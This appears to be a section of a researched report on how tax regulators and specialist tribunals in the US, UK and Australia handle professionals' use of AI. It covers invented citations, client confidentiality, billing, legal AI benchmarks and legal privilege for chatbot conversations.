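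When giving advice, advisers must also ignore the chance that the IRS will never audit a return, though a chatbot asked about a doubtful deduction may well mention that audits are rare.

Competence under Circular 230 requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter needs. The office now expects this to include knowing how AI produces content, where its errors and bias come from, and whether the output is suitable for an IRS matter.

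The heads of a firm must take reasonable steps to make sure it has adequate procedures. For AI, the office expects staff training, rules on handling data, monitoring of accuracy and vetting of outside tools. The heads risk discipline only if they fail through willfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence and people at the firm also show a pattern of breaking the rules, so one employee's bad memo would not normally be enough.

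### Client data

The office tells advisers to put client data only into secure, enterprise-approved AI. A Treasury regulation defines tax return information as anything a person supplies for preparing a return, including even a name or address. Deleting the client's name from a prompt therefore does not necessarily make the rest safe to paste into a public chatbot.

The office's explanation of the risk is partly wrong. The office describes generative AI as a program that continually interacts and learns "from itself", so that one client's data may turn up in an answer about another. The model behind most chatbots does not change while people use it, because the developer trains it before release. One client's data can still appear in an answer about another if the developer trains later models on what users type, or if the tool keeps a memory or a shared store of documents.

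Enterprise contracts usually deal with training on client data, but a shared file store can still mix clients' information within a single firm. If an accountancy firm lets its AI assistant search every client's files, a memo for one builder may draw on a rival builder's profit margins, even though no data has left the firm. Advisers should therefore ask which files a tool can search as well as where it sends data.

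### Who keeps the savings?

Circular 230 forbids unconscionable fees. The office says that charging for time nobody spent, or billing twice for AI-assisted work, may break this rule, depending on the facts. It also says firms should pass on the savings from AI openly and credit the client's account fairly.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) objected and is seeking clarification from the IRS. It argues that the wording leaves no room for firms that price by the value of the work instead of by the hour, and that it ignores the cost of software, training and liability, according to The Tax Adviser's *AICPA seeks IRS clarity on AI guidelines, CPA fees*. AICPA president Mark Koziel said the office could be "overstepping a little bit".

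The institute has an obvious interest in the matter, but it is probably right about fixed prices. Suppose a firm charges a flat $600 for a return, and AI cuts the work from four hours to two. The client gets the same return, and the firm bears the same liability for mistakes. If $600 was a fair price before, it is hard to see why AI would make that price unconscionable. The argument doesn't apply to a firm that bills by the hour and charges for four hours after working two.

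### Discipline

The office can censure (publicly reprimand) an adviser, or suspend or disbar them from practice before the IRS. A disbarred adviser must wait at least five years before asking to return. The office can also impose a monetary penalty on the adviser, the firm or both, of up to the gross income from the misconduct. Advisers get notice and a chance to respond, and can take the matter to an administrative law judge.

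IRS employees must report suspected breaches to the office in writing, so an auditor who finds an invented case in an adviser's letter may have to report the adviser. The office may also quickly suspend an adviser if a court has sanctioned them for frivolous or groundless arguments, or if a state has suspended their licence for cause. A lawyer whose brief cites invented cases could therefore lose the right to deal with the IRS.

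Giving a client a false opinion counts as disreputable conduct if the adviser did so knowingly, recklessly or through gross incompetence, which includes "grossly inadequate" preparation. One missed citation may not meet that standard. An adviser who opened none of the cases in an AI-written opinion would be at much greater risk than one who checked nine out of ten.

The examples the office gives as warnings in its alert are penalties imposed by courts and the case of Deloitte Australia, which agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report containing invented quotes and references. Peck expects future disciplinary cases to help show how much reliance on AI is reasonable, but the public will not see all of them because the office can close a case with a private reprimand.

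A different office may be handling them by then. The Journal of Accountancy reports that in June the IRS announced plans to merge the Office of Professional Responsibility with the office that administers return preparers' identification numbers.

### Advisers in the UK and Australia

In the UK, detailed guidance on AI for tax advisers comes from their professional bodies. Seven of them share a code called Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT), and HMRC's standards for agents reflect it, according to the magazine Tax Adviser. The Association of Accounting Technicians (AAT) applied the code to AI in *Topical Guidance covering the application of PCRT*, which it issued to its members in January 2026.

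The association lists uses such as analysing cryptocurrency transactions, setting out a client's inheritance tax position, checking clients' identities and valuing companies. It tells members to treat AI output as a junior colleague's work and review it sceptically.

Human review is an optional setting in some software that prepares and submits tax returns, so the association advises members to find out how to make sure a review takes place. It also tells them to be cautious with a new version of a familiar tool until it has proved at least as good as the old one. It suggests keeping prompts and copies of relevant web pages as evidence that they took reasonable care.

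On 22 July 2026, after consulting on a draft, Australia's Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax agents, published the final version of *The use of Artificial Intelligence and the Code of Professional Conduct*. Its strictest requirement is that an agent must have each client's permission before disclosing the client's information to a third party. Typing that information into an AI tool may count as disclosure, depending on how the tool works. Clients can give permission through a signed engagement letter or a general authority. The board recommends telling clients who will receive their data, where the recipients will store it and whether AI may be involved.

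| | US alert | UK professional bodies | Australian board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client data | Secure, enterprise-approved tools only | Client's authority needed for disclosure to third parties | Client's permission needed for disclosure to third parties |
| Telling the client | Disclose AI work in general or specific terms, as needed | Consider a statement in the engagement letter and on delivery | Recommended when asking for permission |
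| Checking | Review all AI text before it goes out | Review it like a junior's work, and confirm that cases exist | Verify at each step of the work |
| Records | Firms document how they vet outside tools | Consider keeping prompts and sources | Document each step |

The Australian rule on records is the most demanding. An agent who uses AI to sort a client's expenses, look up a rule and draft a letter should record the checks on all three. This will annoy sole practitioners with hundreds of small returns, but the records would give them evidence of their checks if a client later complained.

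The British and Australian documents, like the American alert, are only guidance, so an adviser who ignores them risks discipline for breaking the code or statute they are based on.

### Software makers and taxpayers

In its *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer*, published on 28 January 2026, HMRC welcomes AI in products that help people with their tax returns. It expects the software to draw on reliable material, such as legislation, case law and HMRC publications, and to let users identify the source data. Where the tax rules are complex, the software should flag this and suggest further investigation or professional advice.

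Many people now ask a general chatbot instead. HMRC's *Spotting bad tax advice online*, part of a public campaign, tells taxpayers not to rely on AI without checking the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. Anyone who sends in a wrong return is responsible for it, wherever the advice came from, and may owe interest and penalties as well as the tax.

HMRC gives the example of chatbots telling people that the deadline for value added tax (VAT) moves if it falls on a weekend or bank holiday. The deadline does not move. Ross Martin's *SME Tax Update 14 May 2026* (2026), a newsletter for accountants, reports that wrong answers from AI and third-party websites were contributing to a growing number of late VAT returns and payments. The chatbots may have picked up the American rule, under which federal tax deadlines move to the next working day. A check for invented cases would not catch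 this mistake, because the answer cites no case.

The British government now has its own chatbot that answers tax questions. The consumer organisation Which? found that one of its answers, about the tax-free personal allowance, was technically right but potentially misleading. The government tells users to follow the links and check the official guidance. Users who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may face a penalty.

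HMRC may be bound by its own wrong advice only in limited circumstances, and it must at least have been reasonable for the taxpayer to rely on that advice. A taxpayer who was told to check the links will find this harder to argue. The instruction is sensible, but many people ask the chatbot because they found the official guidance hard to follow.

### Invented cases in UK tax tribunals

The First-tier Tribunal, where a judge disclosed his own use of AI in *VP Evans*, dealt with an early case of invented citations. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), Felicity Harber appealed against a £3,265 penalty for failing to tell HMRC that she owed capital gains tax on a property sale. She argued that her mental health gave her a reasonable excuse, and cited nine decisions in which the tribunal had supposedly accepted this argument. All nine were fictional, according to PAM Insight's *AI creates fictional cases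 cited by appellant in UK tax tribunal*.

The tribunal concluded that an AI system had generated the citations. It then dismissed Harber's appeal based on the facts and real case law, the accountancy firm RPGCC reports. She had been leading a normal life and collecting rent, and nothing had stopped her from seeking proper tax advice. The £3,265 penalty was for the unreported tax, not the citations.

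Marc Gunnarsson also represented himself. HMRC was pursuing him for £12,918 in pandemic support payments he had claimed as a self-employed person. He won in the First-tier Tribunal, and HMRC appealed to the Upper Tribunal. The day before the 2025 hearing, he filed a skeleton argument that cited three fictitious decisions, according to Scottish Financial News' *Judge scolds taxpayer who used AI to fight HMRC*.

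HMRC could not find the cases, and Gunnarsson filed a new version without them. He accepted at the hearing that he had used AI. *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI*, by the Scottish chartered accountants' body ICAS, explains that the judge referred to the High Court's guidance in *Ayinde*, which concerned lawyers. ICAS considers the *Ayinde* guidance equally relevant to tribunals.

*Elden v HMRC* is more worrying because the taxpayer had professional help. Gary Elden spoke for himself at the hearing, but a firm of chartered accountants had prepared his skeleton argument. It summarised five cases, and HMRC argued that AI had produced the summaries and that they were inaccurate, according to ICAS's *AI at the tax tribunal*. An inaccurate summary is harder to catch than an invented case, because the cited judgment exists and someone has to read it to find the error.

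HMRC asked the First-tier Tribunal to strike out Gary Elden's appeal, mainly because he had repeatedly failed to follow the tribunal's directions. CMS's *First-Tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) Appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal found his accountants' use of AI "professionally incompetent" but let the appeal go on. The headnote of *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) lists the "inaccurate use of AI" next to his lack of co-operation. The decision seems fair, since Elden would otherwise have lost the chance to dispute his tax bill partly because of his accountants' mistake.

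In May 2026, a tax tribunal found that Omar Rafique, a former restaurateur disputing VAT penalties, had not checked several of his letters and skeleton arguments, which AI had generated. They contained fabricated citations, but he avoided contempt proceedings, according to City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC*.

According to the headnote of the First-tier Tribunal's *Omar Rafique v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), Rafique's appeal had already been struck out automatically because he had not supplied the decisions he was challenging or proper grounds of appeal. His use of AI was therefore probably not why the appeal failed.

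HMRC spotted the problem in Gunnarsson's and Elden's cases. Tax tribunals are better placed to catch it than courts where two people without lawyers face each other, because one side is always the tax authority, which knows the case law and has good reason to look up an unfamiliar decision.

### The authorities' own AI

Tax authorities also use AI, and it is hard for taxpayers to check that use. In the alert, the Office of Professional Responsibility mentions detecting fraud and assessing audit risk as possible government uses. The IRS has a separate internal policy whose aim is "trustworthy, transparent, and responsible use" of AI. The policy is based on a statute, executive orders and government-wide directives, one of which requires agencies to follow nine principles.

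The public can learn from such a policy how the IRS approaches AI in general. A taxpayer facing an audit would want to know whether software selected their return and, if so, which entry led to its selection. HMRC expects commercial tax software to let users see the data behind a result and report mistakes in it. Taxpayers could use the same information when a tax authority's software flags their returns, since they have to answer the authority's questions.

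## How do immigration, procurement and other specialist tribunals draw the line?

Specialist tribunals generally let people use AI to research and write their cases, but object when nobody has checked the result. They differ over when to act. The UK's immigration tribunal now makes lawyers vouch for the authorities they cite when they file certain claims, while the American bodies that hear immigration and procurement disputes mostly wait until a false citation turns up. So far, the tribunals with the weakest penalties have not been the ones that demand the most assurances in advance.

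### Two immigration lawyers in London

The Immigration and Asylum Chamber of the UK's Upper Tribunal hears appeals and judicial review claims, in which judges decide whether officials acted lawfully. One of its early AI cases, *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025), concerned a barrister who had cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal judgment generated by ChatGPT. According to EIN, he relied on ChatGPT's output to insist that the judgment was genuine. The judges found that he had acted without integrity, honesty and competence, but had not deliberately submitted false material.

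The Upper Tribunal gave fuller guidance in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which three judges decided in November 2025. ("UK" is an anonymous appellant, not the country.) The decision concerned two lawyers in separate cases.

Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser and solicitor, had cited a Court of Appeal case called *Horleston*. No such case exists, and the reference number he gave belongs to a dispute about equal pay. He first denied using AI, but after checking his browsing history he could find no other explanation and guessed that he had clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search by mistake. The judges tried Google's AI themselves, and each time they reworded the question, it named a different panel that had supposedly decided *Horleston*. All the judges it named could plausibly have been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time.

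Zubair Rasheed was the solicitor responsible for compliance at his firm. His brother, whom he described at the hearing as a "very junior caseworker", had drafted twenty pages of arguments for a judicial review claim. Judge Blundell could not find four of the cases as cited, and one of them was a garbled version of his own decision. The Home Office had complained about other passages but not these four citations, so its lawyers had either missed them or thought them less important.

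Rasheed told the tribunal that his staff had no way to use AI. The judges replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. A firm that bans ChatGPT but lets its staff research the law on Google therefore still gives them access to AI.

The judges saw Rasheed's case mainly as a failure of supervision. They thought it made no difference whether the errors were made by "a hapless trainee or by ChatGPT", because the lawyer in charge should have caught them. They added that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work, since the supervisor has also failed to train the junior. They referred Rasheed to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and would have referred Mohammed too if he hadn't already reported himself.

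Mohammed had also put draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve the wording, and uploaded Home Office decision letters for it to summarise. The judges held that this placed the information in the public domain, breached client confidentiality and waived legal privilege, the client's right to keep legal advice secret. They want such cases reported to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. They recommended tools such as Microsoft Copilot for summaries instead.

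The tribunal is more welcoming to specialist software than to general AI tools. Its judges said that, when used by trained professionals, legal AI programs were a step forward and of "enormous benefit" in focused research. Lawyers may also use general tools for research and drafting, but must check the results rigorously. The English judiciary, by contrast, discourages its own members from using AI for legal research at all.

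### The new claim form

The tribunal has also changed the form on which people apply for judicial review. A legal representative must now sign a statement of truth about every authority in the form and the documents attached to it, confirming that the authority:

- exists
- can be located using the citation given
- supports the proposition for which the lawyer cites it.

The previous statement of truth covered the facts of the claim but did not mention citations. The judges said that other forms would change in the same way, and that a lawyer who signs a form citing a false authority should ordinarily expect to be referred to their regulator.

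The three parts catch different mistakes. *Horleston* would fail the first. Two of Rasheed's four cases were real Upper Tribunal decisions cited with High Court references, so they would fail the second. The third matters most when a case is genuine but the summary is wrong, as HMRC alleged in *Elden*, where accountants had prepared the taxpayer's argument. The form does not mention AI, so nobody has to decide whether a search engine counts as AI.

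The form has two weaknesses. It binds only legal representatives, so a migrant who uses a chatbot without a lawyer makes no such promise. It also depends on the lawyer signing it personally. Rasheed told the judges that a colleague had completed his claim form and signed it in his name, but he could not say which colleague. A longer statement of truth will not make a lawyer check anything if the lawyer never sees it. The USPTO's rule that attorneys must insert their own signatures would be a sensible addition.

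Parliament made the Upper Tribunal a superior court of record with many of the High Court's procedural powers, and the tribunal can call lawyers to a hearing to explain their conduct. Both claims began before the form changed, so the decision doesn't show whether the new statement reduces false citations.

### American immigration courts

The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), part of the Department of Justice, runs the US immigration courts. Its acting director set out the current position in a memorandum of 8 August 2025, Owen (2025), *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in EOIR Proceedings*. EOIR neither bans generative AI nor requires anyone to disclose its use. Individual judges and courts may adopt their own rules, but these need management approval and must appear on EOIR's website, whereas federal judges outside the department can issue a standing order without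 such approval.

The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the immigration courts' decisions, may make rules on AI with the director's approval. Another part of EOIR, the Office of the Chief Administrative Hearing Officer, had already set guidelines for its own cases in a January 2025 decision. Those guidelines prevail over the memorandum if the two conflict.

Lawyers who file invented citations risk professional discipline. Owen lists offering false evidence knowingly or with reckless disregard as one of the grounds, although a lawyer might object that a case citation is legal argument, not evidence. Other grounds fit better, such as failing to represent a client competently or repeatedly filing boilerplate that ignores the client's circumstances. Judges who suspect misuse should report it to EOIR's lawyer discipline programme and, where appropriate, its anti-fraud programme.

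The memorandum does not mention fines, but a federal appeal court can impose them. In June 2026, the Seventh Circuit rejected a Mexican citizen's challenge to his removal and ordered his lawyer to pay $5,000 over two briefs with quotations and citations that ChatGPT had made up, according to *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (Sawicki, 2026).

Owen tells both parties and lawyers to check anything they produce with AI, but the disciplinary rules EOIR relies on apply to practitioners. A migrant without a lawyer who cites an invented case faces no stated penalty, though a judge may well trust the rest of the argument less.

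In May 2025 EOIR also barred its own staff from using unauthorised AI services on government equipment. Judges who misuse any tool it later approves may face discipline.

### Bid protests: warnings, then dismissal

A company that thinks a US federal agency broke the rules when inviting bids for a contract or awarding one can file a bid protest. Many protests go to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO can only recommend that an agency change course, but according to its November 2026 annual report, agencies fully implemented every recommendation that year.

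GAO began warning protesters about invented citations in May 2025, in *Raven Investigations*. The protest was moot because the procuring agency had already cancelled the disputed order, but LexBlog reports that GAO used the decision to criticise unchecked AI drafting for wasting time.

The most serious case so far involved a small Las Vegas company called Oready, which represented itself. GAO warned it on 5 June 2025 that further false citations could bring sanctions. Later that month Oready protested against the terms on which the government was seeking a speech therapist, an occupational therapist and a psychologist for three schools serving Native American communities. GAO asked it to explain 15 citations. The GAO's *Oready, LLC* (2025) describes three kinds of error:

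- decisions that never existed
- a real company's name attached to another company's case number
- real decisions with invented facts and conclusions.

One citation was to a real decision that had supposedly upheld a complaint about letters of intent, but GAO had denied the protest, and the decision never mentioned such letters.

Oready blamed clerical errors in manual research. On 25 September, GAO dismissed the three protests as an abuse of its process without ruling on their merits. It stressed that the fault lay in failing to verify the citations, however Oready had found them. GAO expects the same care from companies with and without lawyers, which is stricter than the English approach to litigants in person. This is easier to justify than it would be in an ordinary court, because much of the relevant case law is GAO's own decisions, which anyone can look up on its website.

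Washington Technology (2025) reported in October that GAO had not imposed sanctions in eight other cases involving false citations. GAO has remained lenient with first offenders. In June 2026 it could not find four decisions cited by a company that had lost its place in the competition for a janitorial contract worth up to $50 million. The company apologised and was not sanctioned, according to Bloomberg Law's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026).

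The GAO's *The JAAW Group, LLC* (2026), decided a month later, shows why sanctions are rare. The company complained that the Army's website had rejected its bid because the instructions on naming files were contradictory. The instructions were consistent, but the company had ignored them and had misspelled the bidder's name in some of the file names. One of the five decisions it cited did not exist, and another was irrelevant. The GAO dismissed the protest for its factual errors and therefore saw no need for a sanction, but warned the company about future filings.

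Dismissal penalizes a company only if its protest might otherwise have succeeded. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation*, a law firm's review of 2025, counted 12 GAO decisions on protests that misused AI, and all 12 protests failed. Most of these companies lost nothing extra by citing invented authorities. Oready filed more protests even after the September dismissal.

GAO can impose a stronger penalty than dismissal. In 2016 it suspended a company from protesting for a year because it had repeatedly filed baseless protests. In *Aim for AdVantage, LLC* (2026), GAO dismissed a protest by a company that had falsely claimed to have spent two hours trying to submit a bid before the deadline. The decision cites the 2016 case and calls dismissal itself "a severe sanction". It also relies partly on *Oready*, so the reasoning that GAO developed for invented cases now also covers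 invented facts, with or without AI.

### Contract appeals boards

In October 2025 the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears payment disputes between contractors and the government, struck out a law firm's reply brief after finding that more than 70% of its citations were inaccurate. The firm admitted using AI and said it had safeguards, which the board called "woefully insufficient", according to Burr & Forman. The board then warned on its website that anyone who drafts with AI must independently check the result.

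Striking out the brief is a more targeted penalty than dismissal because it removes the unreliable arguments but leaves the client whatever case remains in its earlier papers. It is less useful against a company that files everything itself and has put false citations in every document.

Like GAO, the Court of Federal Claims takes the view that using AI breaks no rule but citing fake cases does. Two self-represented litigants in separate cases there cited the same non-existent decision, *Tucker v. United States*. The court suspected that their chatbots had both made up the name from the Tucker Act, the statute that gives the court its jurisdiction. Asking a second chatbot to confirm a case is therefore a poor check, because it may invent the same one.

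Boards must also watch for false evidence, such as forged invoices, that checking citations would not reveal. Robles (2026), in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*, reports that in August 2026 an appeals board found that a contractor in a payment dispute may have used AI to falsify financial documents.

### Do weak penalties lead to declarations?

| Body | Is AI allowed? | Powers used or threatened | Promise required in advance? |
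|---|---|---|---|
| UK Upper Tribunal (immigration) | Yes, with rigorous checks on general tools | A hearing to explain; referral to a regulator | Yes, from representatives seeking judicial review |
| US immigration courts | Yes, unless a local rule says otherwise | Report to discipline and anti-fraud programmes | No national rule |
| GAO | Yes, if checked | Warning; dismissal; suspension from filing | No |
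| Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals | Yes, if checked | Striking out a brief | No, but its website carries a warning |

Of these four, only the tribunal with High Court-style powers has adopted a declaration, probably because declarations work best when there are consequences for breaking them. An immigration lawyer who signs falsely can lose the right to practise, but a small company that represents itself before GAO has no licence at risk. Burr & Forman found that parties without lawyers filed 19 of the 20 procurement cases with AI errors that tribunals decided in 2025.

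The firm nevertheless proposes that procurement tribunals require every filer to disclose any use of generative AI and certify that someone has verified the facts and citations. Careless filers would probably not disclose it, judging by the firm's own figures. The party admitted using a language model in only three of the 20 cases and implausibly denied it in eight.

Certification is more promising, even for companies without lawyers. In *Aim for AdVantage*, GAO reminded the company that federal law makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement to the government. Someone who copies a fake case from a chatbot may believe it is real, but someone who certifies that they have looked up every case when they have looked up none knows that the certificate is false. A certificate would therefore turn a careless mistake into something much more serious. It would also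 warn newcomers about fake cases before they file. GAO now usually gives that warning after it and the agency have spent time searching for the cases.

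## Do the reasons about accuracy and confidentiality still hold?

The reasons for caution that courts, patent offices and tax authorities give most often are that AI invents things and that typing a secret into a chatbot may make it public. Both made sense in 2023, when English judges had only public chatbots. By the end of 2026 the best tools rarely invent anything, but they still miss important points and misread real cases. Secure tools keep documents away from strangers, but they do not make a conversation with a chatbot legally privileged.

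### Is AI's legal analysis still unconvincing?

The English judiciary gives one reason for its advice against using AI for legal analysis, which is that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Yet the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's list of signs that AI may have written a document includes text that seems "highly persuasive and well written" until a closer look reveals obvious errors. These two passages are hard to reconcile, because if chatbot text persuades a casual reader, the danger is that it convinces people when it shouldn't.

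Experts also find AI answers convincing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a blind study by Salinas and colleagues in which sixteen American law professors rated short answers to legal questions and preferred the models' answers to their peers'.

Accuracy is harder to measure. In 2024 Stanford researchers tested legal research services that vendors had advertised as "hallucination-free" and found errors in at least one query in six. Their earlier study of general chatbots had found a rate between 58% and 82%, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. People still quote these figures, but the products tested are now several generations old.

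The fullest comparison with lawyers is *VLAIR*, a report on tests from July 2025 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals AI gave 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist legal products and lawyers at a US firm. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Practising lawyers are a better baseline than the students and research assistants used in many earlier studies, who Posner and Saran doubt can stand in for experienced professionals.

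The result has limits. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which probably lowered their scores, and still beat the AI products on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI also has a commercial relationship with at least one of the companies it tested. The market leaders took no part, and Legal IT Insider reports in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* that it asked LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters why. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, which supplies AI to English judges, so the study provides little evidence about the tool those judges are most likely to use for research.

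### Harder tests

Staff at the same company have since set a stricter test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), with 413 questions that practising American lawyers wrote and reviewed. An answer counts as correct only if every source it cites is genuine and it meets every point on a checklist, which averages nine points. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of thirteen models, got 42.9% of the questions right. Without search tools it got 8.7%, so most of its success came from finding and reading the law rather than from memory.

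Scores have risen since. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.8%, and Opus 4.8 scored 43.8%. Newer models do not always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released after Opus 4.8, scored 39.4%.

No lawyers have taken this test, so nobody knows whether a competent lawyer would score higher than 56%. The marking also involves some judgment, since three attorneys who marked the same answers agreed on only 83% of the individual points. Most wrong answers are nearly right. Opus 4.8 earned 85% of the available credit, and typically failed by omitting an exception or a controlling case. A judge could check every statement in such an answer and still not learn what is missing.

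Judges most need help with questions that require reconciling conflicting authorities, and every model scored lower on these questions than on the rest. The average score on them was 20.7%, compared with 28.4% overall. These results support the US federal judiciary's call for extreme caution on novel legal questions. Average scores also varied by subject, from 48.8% in health law to 15.9% in family law, where many people have no lawyer to catch a mistake.

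The *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, measures legal work on documents, such as reviewing a company's contracts before a takeover. It has 120 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, and a task scores zero if the response contains a single hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8%, while the general-purpose GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0%. OpenAI launched the Astra for Law line in September 2026 as a version of GPT-6 set up for legal research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*).

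Astra for Law made only about three material hallucinations per hundred tasks and met 94.4% of the individual criteria, so its low score comes almost entirely from omissions and other errors. Other models still hallucinate often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came joint second on the Vals AI leaderboard but made 1.68 material hallucinations per task in the Artificial Analysis test. A court that chose a tool by its research score alone could get one that hallucinates in ordinary document work.

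All these tests concern American practice, and English judges have less evidence to go on. In early 2025 the law firm Linklaters put 50 hard questions of English law to two models that were new at the time. Its report, *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, found more accurate answers and fewer fictitious citations than before. Both models scored at least six out of ten, against 3.2 for GPT-4, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI's 'marked improvements' on legal questions*. They were better at summarising well-known areas of law than at applying the law to facts, the Law Gazette reports. Applying the law to facts is closer to what the English judiciary means by legal analysis, so the judiciary's advice was still reasonable for the models of early 2025. The tests of newer models suggest that the advice needs checking again, but not that it is wrong.

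### Invented cases and misread cases

An invented case is the easier error to catch, because software can look up the citation. Such errors became rarer as models improved, but the decline was not steady. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts. The models invented about 25% of their citations in the GPT-3.5 era, 1.23% in mid-2024 and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so each draft takes longer to check.

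A misread case is harder to catch than an invented one, because the citation and even the quotation may be correct. For example, a lawyer might cite a real judgment for the rule that an insurer may refuse a claim when the customer reports it late, although the court allowed this only if the delay harmed the insurer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues more broadly that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable, because the authority must also support the claim in the right jurisdiction and at the right date.

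These errors are common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and that in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. To test why models do this, Demir showed them passages from judgments and asked which of several holdings the court had cited a case for. In 1,670 questions Demir removed the right holding, so the correct answer was "none". Six chatbot-style models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better, but lawyers in a hurry use cheap models too.

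Connecting a model to a legal database does more to reduce invented law than misread law. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems that look up the law before they answer. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim, and the best system used GPT-5. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) notes that such systems can appear to follow their sources while adding inferences the sources do not support. Expensive products can mislead users too. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court in New York examined court papers by someone who had relied on a Westlaw AI tool for points of law and admitted not checking them.

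Software can help find misread cases but cannot reliably confirm that a case was read correctly. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The best system, which used GPT-5, reliably caught non-existent cases and caught 83% of misrepresented holdings, but its overall scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. In Demir's test, accepting a model's answer only when a second model of a different type agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%. It also raised the share of questions that a person had to review needlessly from 3.0% to 12.7%. Disagreement between two tools is therefore a good reason to open the judgment, but someone still needs to read it when they agree.

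People without lawyers probably get worse answers than any of these tests suggest, because lawyers wrote most of the questions. Das and colleagues found that questions typical of ordinary citizens generally produced more errors than those typical of legal experts, and that questions with a false assumption were especially risky. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) identifies the same danger. For example, a tenant might ask how soon they must leave after the landlord's text message, and the chatbot might give a date without asking whether a text message was valid notice.

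### What a secure tool solves

The English judiciary tells judges that public chatbots retain every question and can use it to answer other people. Like the IRS alert, this overstates the risk, because models do not normally learn while people use them. The judiciary also recommends switching off chat history, which it expects to prevent training, but still tells judges to assume that they have disclosed whatever they type. This is sensible because a judge cannot inspect what the company does with the text.

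A contract deals with most of the confidentiality risk, because the court can sue a supplier that breaks a promise not to train on its data or show it to other customers. Confidentiality is no longer a good reason to stop English judges from summarising confidential files with either of their two secure systems, Copilot and the in-house system mentioned in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026).

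Some confidentiality risks remain. Data may be stored in a country whose courts can order its release, which is presumably why English judges may use only tools that keep it in the UK. The supplier's engineers may need access to fix faults or investigate misuse. If a judge used Copilot to check a draft judgment in a claim against Microsoft, the other party could reasonably feel uneasy, even if the contract forbade anyone at the company to look at it. An in-house system run by the ministry would avoid that problem, but the ministry is itself a party to many cases.

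### Is a conversation with a chatbot privileged?

In November 2025 FBI agents searching a Dallas mansion found 31 documents that Bradley Heppner, the target of a securities fraud investigation, had produced with Anthropic's Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026). Heppner's lawyers argued that legal privilege covered the documents because he had typed information from his lawyers into Claude, made the documents to prepare for talking to them, and later shared the documents with them.

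In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government in *United States v. Heppner*, finding that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, covered Heppner's exchanges with Claude (Rakoff, 2026). Attorney-client privilege requires that a communication be between client and lawyer, be kept confidential, and be made for the purpose of legal advice. Heppner's documents failed at least two of these requirements and probably all three, according to Day on Torts' *No Privilege for AI*. His lawyers also conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

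A secure tool would have helped only with confidentiality, because Claude is not a lawyer, whatever the contract says. Bloomberg Government concludes that the reasoning also applies to some business-grade services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions, and suggests that companies have their lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters.

The decision is narrower than some headlines implied. According to Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), Rakoff applied ordinary principles of privilege, and using AI does not automatically waive it. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that privilege may cover AI use that a lawyer directs, under a doctrine that already protects some of the outside help lawyers hire. It also lists *Warner v Gilbarco* as protecting AI-assisted work product. American lawyers therefore cannot assume that their AI use will be protected, or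 that it won't be.

English law gives litigants in person no more protection. The Upper Tribunal has held that uploading confidential documents to a public tool waives privilege, but a person without a lawyer may not have privilege in the first place. According to the lawyers Tumbridge and Peake, Sir Colin Birss accepted in his April 2026 speech that a litigant's exchange with a chatbot may not be protected. He hinted that the law might develop, but pointed to a 2013 decision in which the Supreme Court left any extension of privilege to Parliament.

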